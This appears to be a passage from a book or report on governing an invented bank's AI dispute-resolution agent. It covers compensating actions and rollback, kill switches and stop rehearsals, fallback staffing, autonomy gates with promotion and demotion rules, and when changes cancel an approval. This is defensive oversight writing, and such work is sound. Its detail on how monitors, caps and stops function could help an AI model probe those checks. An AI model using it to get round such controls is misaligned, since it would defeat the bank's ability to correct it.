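Programmers have a long-established method for pairing actions with their compensation. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem dealt with database jobs that run for so long that locking the records until the end would hold up everyone else. They split such a job into steps that each take effect at once, and gave each step a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps for everything it has completed, in reverse order. A saga with n steps therefore ends in one of two ways:

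T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Here T is a step, C is its compensation, and j is the last step the software completed. For the dispute agent, a saga might consist of making a payment, sending a letter and closing the claim.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Credit $120 to the customer | C₁: take back $120 |
| T₂ | Send a letter announcing the credit | C₂: send a second letter withdrawing the first |
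| T₃ | Close the claim | None needed, because it is the last step |

If the first two steps succeed but the software cannot close the claim because the merchant has just refunded the customer, it runs C₂ and then C₁. The reverse order is useful because the second letter goes out before the bank takes the money.

The software logs each step it starts and finishes so that it can continue after a crash. If it crashes during C₁, the log may not show whether the debit went through, and repeating the command could take $120 twice. Tallam proposes an architecture for controlling agents that uses the saga method and saves a token with each action before the action takes effect. A payment system that receives the same token twice can ignore the second command.

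Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to recover by continuing from a saved point to the end. This is often better for work that is half-finished when the system is stopped. If an employee finds that a credit was justified but no letter went out, she should send the letter.

The method has trouble with actions that people outside the bank have already relied on. If the customer has spent the $120, the debit fails or overdraws her account. She may have borrowed money at high interest after reading a denial letter, and sending a second letter doesn't reimburse her for the interest. If another of the bank's agents has filed a suspicious activity report, the bank can correct it, but investigators may already have acted on it.

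A saga also runs its compensating steps only when the software detects a failure. During the faulty weekend, every repeat payment posted, every letter went out and every claim closed, so the software detected no failure. Employees have to find those cases and start the compensation themselves days later, when customers have had more time to act on the wrong decisions.

Tallam accepts that some effects cannot be repaired, and proposes that the institution classify each action in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable. An agent could take a non-compensable action only if the policy explicitly authorised it. The system can block an action without having to compensate for it only until the action takes effect outside the system. Tallam also acknowledges that rollback is the part of the design that goes furthest beyond what existing software for running agents can do.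 Saving the agent's state before each action takes more storage as the agent works with more material. Agents that work at the same time can interfere with one another's repairs. If an employee has already recovered a repeat payment, an agent working from an older copy of the account might recover it again, so the software must check the current balance and history first.

One part of the design goes too far for the dispute agent. Under Tallam's proposal, permission to act under some condition includes permission to compensate for the action if the condition later proves false. An agent that may credit a customer because the merchant has no proof of purchase could then take the money back when proof turned up. Calder's limits prohibit the agent from making such debits. She has good reason to keep that prohibition, because a mistaken debit harms the customer and the law requires notice before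 the bank takes back certain credits. She should treat every compensating action as a separate action with its own limit.

She can also make more actions cancellable by delaying them. Suppose the bank holds each denial letter for a day before printing it, which fits within the three business days that Regulation E allows for reporting an outcome. If a fault turned half the agent's decisions into wrong denials, and employees found and stopped it within seven hours, all 98 wrong letters would still be in the print queue. The bank could delete them before any reached a customer.

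### Finding and correcting the affected cases

Employees should search for affected cases by version rather than by date. Some claims that version 3 handled may have taken effect after the stop, and employees may have approved others on its recommendation. The monitoring system's decision records list the version behind each decision. The bank also needs to know whether the fault began with version 3. If experts read 60 random decisions from the week before version 3 was introduced and none shows the fault, they can be about 95% confident that it affected fewer than 5% of decisions that week.

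How long the search takes depends on whether the fault leaves a mark. In 74 hours the agent makes 2,072 decisions, and in the weekend's fault about half of them are second credits on claims the ledger already shows as paid. An engineer can list those in minutes. A misreading of merchants' replies leaves no such mark. In a bank without Calder's cap on denials, a fault of that kind could also spoil half of 2,072 decisions, and employees would have to reopen every one:

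2,072 cases × 15 minutes = 518 hours

At $40 an hour, the review costs about $20,700. If all 1,036 wrong decisions were denials, correcting them at $240 each would cost about $249,000. That is four times Calder's monthly budget for redress, and her acceptance requires the bank to pay the rest.

Reviewers will miss some errors. If they catch 60%, the rate assumed earlier for approvals, about 414 of the 1,036 errors would remain uncorrected. They should do better here because they know what the fault looks like, and the bank can check this by hiding known examples among the files.

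The bank should first correct the cases of wrongly denied customers, because they are without their money while it works through the list. It should credit them and write to them without waiting for them to complain, since many will have believed the first letter. Recovering repeat payments can wait a few days, although the customers are more likely to have spent the money by then.

Employees must also trace how other systems used the wrong decisions. Every repeat payment counts towards a customer's limit of $1,000 in 90 days, so her next valid claim might go to an employee unnecessarily. A wrong denial might raise her score in a fraud model, and the error will affect her again if the bank corrects the claim but not the score.

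### Deciding claims without the agent

While the agent is off, about 20,000 claims a month still arrive for it. At 20 minutes a claim, they need 6,667 hours of work, or about 42 full-time employees working 160 hours a month. If the bank has cut the team to ten, those employees have 1,600 hours a month. They already spend 333 of those hours on 1,000 claims above $500, which leaves time for about 3,800 of the agent's claims. The backlog therefore grows by about 16,200 claims a month.

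The first deadline is ten business days, or about 14 calendar days. Suppose employees always take the oldest claim first, and can decide a share s of the claims that arrive. After a stop of D days, they have dealt with the claims from the first s × D days, so the oldest one still waiting is (1 − s) × D days old. This gives

longest stop without a missed deadline = 14 ÷ (1 − s)

For ten employees, s is 0.24 and the answer is about 18 days.

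| Employees | Claims decided a month | Monthly growth in backlog | Longest stop without a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 14 days |
| 10 | 4,800 | 15,200 | 18 days |
| 20 | 9,600 | 10,400 | 27 days |
| 30 | 14,400 | 5,600 | 50 days |
| 42 | 20,160 | None | No limit |

Ten employees would delay the bank's first missed deadlines by only about four days compared with having nobody. If they first spent 518 hours reviewing the faulty decisions, about a third of a month's work for the ten of them, they would lose most of that delay, and the bank would start missing deadlines after about 15 days.

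The bank can extend its deadline to 45 days, or 90 for debit-card purchases in shops, by giving provisional credits, which a simple program could issue. But after a month with the system stopped, the bank would have credited 15,200 waiting customers with about $1.8 million. If a fifth of the claims are invalid, roughly $365,000 of that would have gone to people who were owed nothing.

A partial stop may be enough if the fault affects only one kind of action. If the agent wrongly denies claims but still pays correctly, employees can take over the 4,000 denials a month while the agent keeps crediting customers. Those denials and the claims above $500 would take about 1,670 hours a month, slightly more than ten people can do.

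The backlog also complicates the restart. After a three-day stop, about 1,500 claims are waiting, and the agent would credit about 1,200 of them. Its daily cap of $80,000 is only $15,500 above the ordinary daily level, so it would need more than nine days to catch up. Calder could raise the cap for two weeks, if the ceiling allows, but a fault that the engineers had missed could then do more damage.

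Cutting the team from 42 people to ten saves about $205,000 a month, and a bank that kept all 42 in case the agent was stopped would lose most of the agent's benefit. Trained employees can instead move to other departments and return when needed. But before the bank cuts the team, it should show that within about 15 days of a stop it can either restart the agent or bring in 32 more trained people. If it has to recruit and train them, and this takes three months, the backlog will reach about 45,600 claims.

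### Rules on stopping and recovery

Financial law has required a kill switch for trading software for years. The rule comes from RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's MiFID II directive on financial markets. The UK kept the standard after Brexit. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, which it needs to pick out a faulty algorithm rather than stop everything. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, called an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly in *Kill functionality* (2017).

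The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion regulation, requires trading venues to have their own kill switch. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it has a technical problem and cannot cancel them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the venue or the regulator. The invented bank could similarly arrange for its payment processor to hold the agent's credits if the bank's own stop fails.

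A trading firm's kill function cancels only orders that have not yet traded. Knight Capital would have lost less with one, but it would still have owned the shares it had bought. The duty to have a kill function covers trading algorithms but not agents that settle disputes or decide benefits.

UK operational resilience rules cover more kinds of work. Banks, insurers and many other firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the most disruption they can accept, including how long it can last. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. A UK bank that set a tolerance of ten business days for disputed payments would have to show that its fallback could meet that limit, much as in the staffing table.

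The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, is more specific about technology. Financial firms must set targets for how quickly each function is restored and how much recent data can be lost. They must be able to restore backups on systems separate from the originals, and then check and reconcile the data. Most firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions.

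Both regimes deal mainly with interruptions and lost data. Neither sets out how to find customers whom an agent has harmed while staying online.

UK authorities are giving recovery more attention. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November concludes that firms need credible arrangements to recover quickly, and that intervention cannot be expected to prevent all disruption. The committee pointed to recent Google Cloud and Microsoft outages, in which one provider's failure affected many firms. From 18 March 2027, firms will report their dependence on important suppliers in a common format. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that in October Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, called for "bare metal" recovery options for core services, which it describes as systems entirely independent of a bank's main technology.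 She was concerned with cyberattacks, but a bank could also fall back on a separate system if an AI agent damaged its main one.

### Stopping many systems at once

If many AI trading agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could amplify a fall in prices. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations that show which features of agents' design cause such herding. In her June speech, Breeden said this research could also examine whether there should be a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market when faulty AI sets off a crash. She did not propose such a safeguard, and said that, on current evidence, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

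*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) presented a 30 September article by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, as a call for a kill switch. The passage quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* is less specific. Bailey wrote that regulation was not the right place to start, and that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first."

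Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests that payment and other financial systems could serve as reversible chokepoints for controlling agents from outside. An authority could block agents' payments and release them later, whereas shutting down an agent mid-task may leave work half done. But customers whose payments the authority blocked would still have to wait.

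Stopping many systems at once can do harm. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system but also impedes payments across the financial system. A similar problem can arise in trading when an agent has bought shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in their price. If a switch stops the agent between the two trades, the firm is left with the risk that the second trade was meant to remove.

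Fallbacks can also fail together. If ten banks like the invented one used the same model and had to stop it on the same day, they would need 320 extra employees who knew how to decide disputed payments. A contractor who had promised 32 people to each bank couldn't supply all ten banks at once. An authority considering a market-wide stop would therefore need to know which services depend on the agents, and whether backup staff and simpler systems can take over all of those services at the same time.

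A market-wide switch would be most useful against fast failures. The Bank of England's June minutes contrast contagion that spreads within minutes of an outage with similar errors that build up slowly across firms and may become apparent only when someone compares them. If several banks' agents misread the same dispute rule, each bank might see only a small rise in denials, and nobody would have a reason to use the switch.

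### Rehearsing a stop

A written procedure doesn't show how long it takes to stop the system, so the invented bank could rehearse in two parts. In the first, testers outside Calder's department install a faulty version in a copy of the system, with copied claims, invented customers and no connection to real payments or mail. They start it at an unannounced time, preferably at night or on a weekend, with 100 wrong decisions planted among correct ones. The employees on duty have to notice the fault, stop the agent, and find and correct the wrong decisions.

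In the second part, the bank stops the live agent for one working day and sends the real claims to its employees. This delays some customers slightly, but it is the only way to find out whether the fallback team can still do the work. The results below are invented.

| Measurement | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 6 hours | A repeat-payment fault would cost about $10,000 before anyone noticed |
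| Stopping time | 65 minutes, including 50 spent looking for someone with authority | Give the engineer on duty the power to stop the agent |
| Actions completed after the order to stop | 11 credits and 4 letters | Extend the stop to the payment and print queues |
| Planted errors found | 91 of 100 | Employees would miss about 93 of 1,036 real ones |
| Time to decide a claim by hand | 26 minutes | A full fallback needs 54 employees, not 42 |
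| Time to have a tested earlier version ready | 5 days | Ten employees can cover this stop without missing a deadline |

Testers should also record how often employees overturn correct decisions and how often the fallback team makes wrong decisions itself. A team that clears claims quickly but gets 6% of them wrong would do twice as much harm per claim as the agent normally does.

A technical rehearsal tests only the fault that the testers planted. Members of the AI Consortium recommended wargaming, in which participants work through a simulated crisis, to explore failures that nobody can forecast. Calder could give her colleagues a harder case on paper, where the earlier version has the same fault and the vendor needs two months to repair it. They would have to name the 32 extra people who would decide claims and say what day each could start. If most could start only after the first 15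 days, the bank would have to keep a larger team.

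## Deciding whether to extend autonomy

Ruth Calder has limits, alarms and a stop procedure for an agent that acts alone, but she still has to decide whether to let it do so. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, Hsu (2024) urged banks to decide in advance where they will pause before giving AI more to do. He had concluded from the growth of derivatives before 2008 and of crypto before 2022 that competing firms can't tell when to slow down and let their controls catch up.

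Hsu took his model from electronic trading, where computers first gave traders information, then helped them trade faster, and finally traded by themselves. He expected AI to pass through the same three phases, which he called inputs, co-pilots and agents, and he wanted a gate between each phase and the next. A gate is a decision point at which an organisation must have specified evidence before a system moves to a higher stage of autonomy. Hsu would open a gate only when proper controls were in place and accountability was clear. He didn't say how much evidence would prove either, and several schemes published in 2026 are meant to be more specific.

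### From shadow running to acting alone

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose four steps that would suit the dispute agent. In the first, called shadow running, the agent decides live cases, but software only records its decisions and doesn't carry them out. In the second, employees must approve every action. In the third, the agent acts without approval and people check a sample afterwards. In the fourth, it acts within its limits under the bank's ordinary monitoring. The third and fourth steps both count as acting alone, but the third has heavier checking.

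Shadow running can reveal faults before they harm anyone. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that screened new customers in shadow mode at a Vietnamese commercial bank. By their account, it processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Prepared tests can easily miss such a detail. In a separate experiment, their method of generating test scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements they checked, compared with 33.1% for a common alternative.

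Larsen and Moghaddam set the level of autonomy separately for each skill. A sales agent might assess new leads without supervision but only draft contract negotiations. Calder could likewise let the agent issue credits without approval while still requiring approval for denials. She can then raise the dollar limit from $100 to $200 to $500, or increase the share of cases the agent decides alone. If she starts with a random tenth of eligible claims, she can compare them with the other nine-tenths, and a fraudster can't be sure that a claim will go unchecked.

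For the invented bank, the three gates for credits might require the following.

| Gate | Errors | Limits | Monitoring | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running to approval of every action | The agent errs no more often than employees on the same claims | Every prohibited action fails when testers attempt it | Software saves a complete record of each decision | Employees can carry on deciding all claims |
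| Approval to sampled review | Wrong credits stay below a maximum, and serious errors are below 0.1% | Every cap holds when testers try to exceed it | Employees notice a planted fault within a set time | Employees have rehearsed a stop and repair, and the fallback is large enough |
| Sampled review to acting alone within limits | The same maximums hold for credits made without approval | No credit has got past a limit | Complaints and losses agree with the samples | Employees have stopped the live agent for a day |

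A serious error here means paying the wrong person, paying a claim twice or revealing one customer's details to another. The agent wrongly credits about 2.5% of claims, so it would be unrealistic to require a rate of 0.1% for ordinary mistakes before extending its autonomy.

Failure in any one column blocks the move, because a good result in one column can't make up for a bad one in another.

### What a record under approval leaves out

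Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give a formula for promotion. They measure each of an agent's skills by its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The agent moves up when

correction rate now < correction rate three periods ago,
and correction rate now ≤ a fixed maximum,
and a person authorises the promotion

If the firm has a validated way to score quality automatically, a set proportion of the outputs must also reach a minimum score.

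The first condition proves little. An agent that hasn't changed will meet it by chance almost half the time, and an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago can never meet it.

The second condition is more useful but easier to satisfy for the wrong reason. If 3% of the dispute agent's proposals are wrong and employees catch 60% of the errors, the correction rate is 1.8%. If they catch only 20%, it drops to 0.6%. If the maximum correction rate were 1%, the bank would promote the agent because its employees had stopped checking properly. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend planting occasional errors to test the employees. Calder can avoid most of it by having independent experts check the agent's proposals before employees correct them.

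Even then, 3,000 good proposals may not predict how well the system will handle payments without approval. A fraudster who learns that the bank credits small claims without approval has a reason to submit claims for $99. Employees who approve every action also stop some errors before they take effect, so nobody has yet had to trace or repair one.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. Suppose a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, and prices then become much more volatile. The test results are still valid, but they no longer justify the same authority. Shajari's system would restrict the agent, perhaps to smaller trades or to recommendations, even though the agent itself has not changed. It could restore or widen that authority, up to the ceiling,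 when new evidence justified it.

By the same reasoning, the dispute agent's record under approval is good evidence of its judgement but weaker evidence of what will happen when it pays without approval. The sampled review stage is meant to collect the missing evidence while the amounts are small.

### Taking authority away

Demotion returns an agent to a lower stage of autonomy when a trigger is met. Most of the schemes make demotion easier than promotion. Weber and Taneja's software demotes an agent automatically if its correction rate gets too high or its cases become too unfamiliar. The agent must then qualify again and be reauthorised by a person. Larsen and Moghaddam let a simple control program lower an agent's level after a severe decline, but only a person may raise it.

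When an agent's authority is reduced, the reduction must also apply to work already in the queue. Shajari does this by numbering each version of the agent's authority. For example, an order may receive permission under version 41, but the agent's trading limit is lowered before the order goes out. The current version is then 42, so the final checkpoint rejects the order.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated what happens when a rule gives authority slowly and withdraws it quickly. At each interval the rule calculates

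readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The agent moves up one level on a six-level scale after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the next level's threshold. It falls immediately if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval. The researchers compared this with a symmetric rule, which requires three consecutive readings to move the agent in either direction. They ran both rules on the same 100 synthetic histories and counted how many of 20 intervals of poor performance the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

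| How readiness declined | Fast-demotion rule | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 intervals | 9.8 intervals |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast rule was much better in a sudden decline and much worse in a gradual one. When the total drop in readiness of about 0.3 was spread over ten intervals, the score fell by only roughly 0.03 per interval, so the rule never reacted, however low the score became.

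After a sudden decline, the agent waited an average of 9.2 intervals to regain authority with a safety margin of 0.03, and 12.6 with a margin of 0.07. Requiring four good readings instead of two lengthened the average wait from 9.5 to 11.7. Moving the demotion trigger between 0.05 and 0.15 had no effect. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score is, but they haven't tested one. They used artificial scores and no real agent, but the failure to catch slow declines follows from the rule itself and would affect any bank that watched only for sudden changes. Calder's cumulative-sum chart also covers slow declines.

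### Assurance levels and hard blocks

How much a bank should rely on its evidence also depends on who produced it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the institution compiles a description of the agent from its own documents and settings, without testing it. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

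An agent can have different levels for its autonomy, domain, permitted actions and controls, and its overall level is the lowest of the four. If an outside assessor had verified the dispute agent's caps but nobody had examined whether employees read what they approve, the agent would be at Level 1. Hsu and colleagues consider Level 3 suitable for higher-risk agents, but leave the choice to the firm or its regulator. Calder might accept Level 1 for shadow running, Level 2 when a person approves every action, and Level 3 for any greater autonomy.

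A bank could instead combine its evidence into a single score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index, which scores an agent from 0 to 100 based on its behaviour, context (its instructions, data and tools), compliance and governance. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai and built the index into the ProofAgent software, so he has a commercial interest in its success.

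The index multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, so a low rating reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average. If the dispute agent scored 97, 90, 90 and 30, the average would be 77 and the index 70. Both exceed 65, the threshold for "ready with caveats", despite the governance rating of 30. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, which cap the score at 64 if there is a critical safety failure, missing compliance evidence or an unresolved governance problem. The software also reports the score before the cap, so developers can tell whether a blocked agent is improving.

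He tested the index on 12 configurations: three models, each used in healthcare and finance with both weak and strong instructions and controls. Each configuration then went through a new set of adversarial tests. All six blocked configurations failed and all three rated "ready" passed, but two of the three rated "ready with caveats" also failed. The experiment can't show whether hard blocks help, because the six blocked configurations had scored below 65 anyway. The arithmetic above is a better argument for hard blocks, because it shows how three good ratings can hide a bad one.

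| Scheme | Condition for more authority | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, and a person's authorisation | 40 to 60 prompts per comparison, scored by a model; promotion untested |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | A person's decision for each skill | None |
| Shajari | Valid evidence that applies to present conditions | A simulated broker |
| Shihab and colleagues | Three high readings in a row | 100 synthetic histories |
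| Hsu and colleagues | The assurance level that the firm or regulator requires | A working draft, circulated for comment |
| Bousetouane | High ratings and no hard block | 12 configurations in adversarial tests |
| Tuan and Sanyal | More test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level | Generated scenarios, and shadow running at one bank |

Only Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent working on a bank's live cases, and they did not give it more authority. There appears to be no published record of how agents performed in regulated work after gaining authority under any scheme in the table. A bank can use the structure of these schemes, but it has to choose its own thresholds.

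### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives a simple rule:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent with 27 clean cases could still be making a serious error in about one case in ten. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean cases, and more if it finds any errors.

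| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Time at 800 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.8 months |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5.9 months |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7.9 months |

The test is hard to pass. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. The test also assumes that experts notice every serious error. If they notice 80%, then 3,000 cases with no detected serious errors show only that the rate is below 0.125%.

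Correlated errors weaken the result further. Suppose the 3,000 claims come from 300 merchants, ten from each, and the agent tends to misread either all of a merchant's documents or none. If errors on the same merchant's claims have a correlation of 0.2, the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges shows that ten claims are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. All 3,000 then count as about 1,070, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.28%. If the merchant's documents alone decide whether the agent errs, the claims count as only 300 and the bound is 1%. The fault at the Vietnamese bank was of this kind, since a single rule affected every accented name. Calder's experts should therefore sample from as many merchants and types of dispute as they can.

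The mix of claims can also change after the test. If a tenth of the 3,000 cases were subscription disputes, the bank has only 300 of them without a serious error, so the serious error rate in that group could still be 1%. If subscription disputes grew to three-tenths of all claims, they alone could cause serious errors in 0.3% of cases, three times the maximum.

Repeated checking is a subtler problem because it gives an agent more chances to pass. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test once. If the bank checks at 3,000 cases, again at 4,750 with one error allowed, and again at 6,300 with two, the chance rises to about 9%. Restarting the count after every error is worse, because the same agent will eventually get 3,000 clean cases in a row, after about two years on average at 800 cases a month.

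A sequential test lets the bank check the results as often as it likes. In a simple version of the method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, each clean case adds one point to a running score and each serious error subtracts 2,010. The agent passes if the score reaches 3,750. These numbers are based on how likely the results would be at two serious-error rates, an unacceptable 0.1% and a good 0.02%. The bank must choose both rates before the test starts. An agent whose true rate is 0.1% or higher has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the bank checks the score after every case.

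With no errors, a sequential test takes 750 more cases than the fixed test, or nearly another month. One error raises the total to about 5,760 cases. The sequential test doesn't correct for related errors or a changing mix of claims, so the bank still has to choose its sample carefully.

### May the agent credit claims under $100 alone?

Suppose employees at the invented bank still approve everything the agent does. Each month the agent handles about 10,000 claims for less than $100, averaging $55, and proposes to credit 8,000 of them. The builders ask that the agent be allowed to pay these credits without approval, with a sample reviewed afterward. Calder plans to look at the results only once, after 3,000 cases. Experts check 800 of the proposed credits a month, so reaching 3,000 will take nearly four months and cost about $40,000.

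| Requirement | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 3.5% of credits are wrong | 75 wrong in 3,000, or 2.5%, with a plausible range of 2.0% to 3.1% | Pass |
| Serious errors are below 0.1% | None in 3,000 | Pass |
| The limits hold | Testers attempted every prohibited action and tried to exceed every cap, and the checking service refused each request | Pass |
| Employees notice a planted fault within eight hours | The duty manager noticed repeat credits after six | Pass |
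| Employees have rehearsed a stop and repair | The bank has a written procedure that nobody has tried | Fail |

Calder has to refuse because nobody has tried the stop procedure, so she doesn't know how long it would take. The agent would credit about 11 of these claims an hour, worth $610 in total. If a fault made it pay each one twice and employees noticed after six hours, a stop that took one more hour would limit the loss to about $4,300, while one that took three days would let it reach nearly $48,000.

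The builders reasonably object that delaying for two weeks to rehearse costs around $50,000, since approving 8,000 credits a month takes about 2,670 hours and costs $107,000. That is more than the bank would lose even in the slow stop. But this comparison covers a single fault whose size Calder already knows, and she will need the same procedure for faults that nobody has thought of. In the rehearsal described earlier, employees spent 50 of 65 minutes looking for someone with authority to stop the agent, a problem that checking credits would not have revealed, however many were correct. The bank could also have avoided the two-week delay by rehearsing during the four months when the experts were checking claims.

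Once employees have fixed the procedure and rehearsed it successfully, Calder can start by giving the agent authority over a random tenth of the eligible claims. The agent would then make about 800 credits a month alone, few enough for the experts to check every one. If the results match the earlier record, she can extend its authority to half the claims and then to all of them, while the experts continue to check 800 a month.

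She also needs a trigger for demotion, and a sensible one would be two serious errors in a month's 800 checks. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 0.02% would reach it by chance about once in seven years. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the agent would reach it in nine months out of ten. The bank should look for the cause of even a single serious error, since every similar claim may have the same fault.

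### Human errors and the cost of waiting

The builders could fairly object to the error requirement, since nobody makes employees prove a serious error rate below 0.1% before letting them credit $55. Suppose employees deciding these claims by hand make serious errors in 0.3% of them, and the agent in 0.15%. The agent would fail the requirement even though it would cut serious errors on 8,000 credits a month from 24 to 12. The bank should therefore have experts check employees' decisions as well as the agent's, without telling them who made each one, and use the employees' results to set the agent's maximum serious error rate. Many banks may never have measured their employees this way.

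The argument is weaker for the other requirements. An employee who misreads a rule affects the 480 or so claims she decides in a month, and a colleague may correct her, while an agent that misreads the rule makes the same mistake on all 20,000 claims. Shajari adds that institutions can give employees wide discretion partly because supervision, professional duties and the prospect of losing their jobs restrain them, and that these safeguards don't transfer directly to software. It is reasonable to allow the agent the same error rate as the staff, but it needs stricter limits and a faster way to stop it.

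Waiting also delays customers' money. If approval adds two days to each credit, four months of testing would mean a two-day delay for 32,000 customers. In StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026), an automatic transcript of an April podcast interview, Hsu himself now argues that waiting has become a risk for banks, as it did with cloud computing. He also says that gatekeeping works well for single-purpose models but fits open-ended agents poorly. That challenges the practice of testing an agent once and then trusting it everywhere, but it applies less to a gate for one action, below one amount, with demotion if the results get worse.

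The case for moving quickly on small credits is strong, because the bank bears most of the cost when the agent wrongly pays $55, while a delay hurts the customer. But a wrong denial hurts a customer more than waiting two days for a correct answer. Calder can therefore move faster on credits without relaxing her standard for denials.

She can also get the evidence sooner. Checking 3,000 claims costs $40,000 whether the experts take four months or one, and each month of approval she avoids saves about $107,000. To finish in a month, she would need six or seven full-time experts instead of two. But a single month may include no holiday rush, no new kind of fraud and few changes in merchants' documents. She could check 3,000 claims in the first month, grant authority over a tenth of the cases if every requirement is met, and wait for results from a busier season before extending it to the rest.

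## Deciding which changes cancel an approval

After her experts find no serious error in 3,000 credits, Ruth Calder lets the dispute agent pay claims under $100 on its own. The experts tested one model with one set of instructions and tools, on the claims customers happened to file in those months. If the vendor replaces the model in March, those results will be for a system the bank no longer runs.

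### What an approval covers

An approval should apply to a specific configuration, because almost everything behind a product's name can change while the name stays the same. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues tie each claim of reliability to one deployed agent. The dispute agent's configuration consists of the model version, the instructions, anything the agent remembers from earlier claims, its tools, its credentials, the mix of claims and the accountable owner.

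The bank could compute a fingerprint of every file in the configuration and cancel the approval whenever the fingerprint changed. Zhang and Zhang point out that this would also reject many harmless changes. If employees had to approve all 8,000 small credits for a month after each spelling correction, every correction would cost about $107,000. But checking only the list of tools would miss changes to instructions, memory and controls, and to the software inside a tool.

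### Sorting changes in advance

Hsu and colleagues propose that each approval include an invalidation list, which names the changes that cancel the approval. These usually include a new kind of work, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, a new owner, and new ways for agents to delegate to one another. A change to the model or its surrounding software also cancels the approval if it could alter the behaviour that the bank tested. Other changes need only partial retesting or no action. Hsu and colleagues don't specify exactly which changes belong in each category, so the table gives an invented answer for the dispute agent.

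| Change | Response | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct a spelling mistake in the template for case notes | Log it | No decision depends on the template |
| Engineers add a rule on subscription disputes to the instructions | Partial retest | Rerun stored subscription disputes and a random sample of other claims |
| Subscription disputes grow from a tenth to three-tenths of claims | Partial retest | Experts check recent ones, and employees approve new ones meanwhile |
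| The vendor replaces the model | Suspend | Any decision may change |
| The agent starts saving notes on closed claims for later use | Suspend | A merchant's false statement could influence other claims |
| The agent receives a new tool or login | Suspend | The tests did not cover what it can now do |
| Ruth Calder changes jobs | Suspend | Nobody in post has accepted the errors |
| Engineers change the checking service | Stop the agent until testers have tried every limit again | All the other limits depend on it |

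"Suspend" here means the agent returns to acting with approval. The bank can avoid most suspensions by testing its own changes before installing them, while the approved version keeps working. It needs to suspend the approval mainly for changes it cannot control or discovers too late.

An engineer who wants to install a change has a reason to call it minor. The independent risk reviewer should therefore decide which row applies, and a change that fits no row should cancel the approval until the reviewer has considered it.

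Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an added software component and an edited setting that together open a network connection. An expiry date on an approval limits how many such changes can accumulate. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, an approval lasts at most one month. Calder's experts need nearly four months to check 3,000 credits, so she could renew her approval monthly only by relying on the ordinary monthly samples.

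### When only the task changes

Zhang and Zhang call the list of changes that leave an approval in force its transition envelope. The envelope and the ceiling are separate tests. If the bank moves the agent to another company's model, the agent may request the same actions as before, all below the ceiling, but the control system would still suspend the approval if the envelope did not allow a change of provider.

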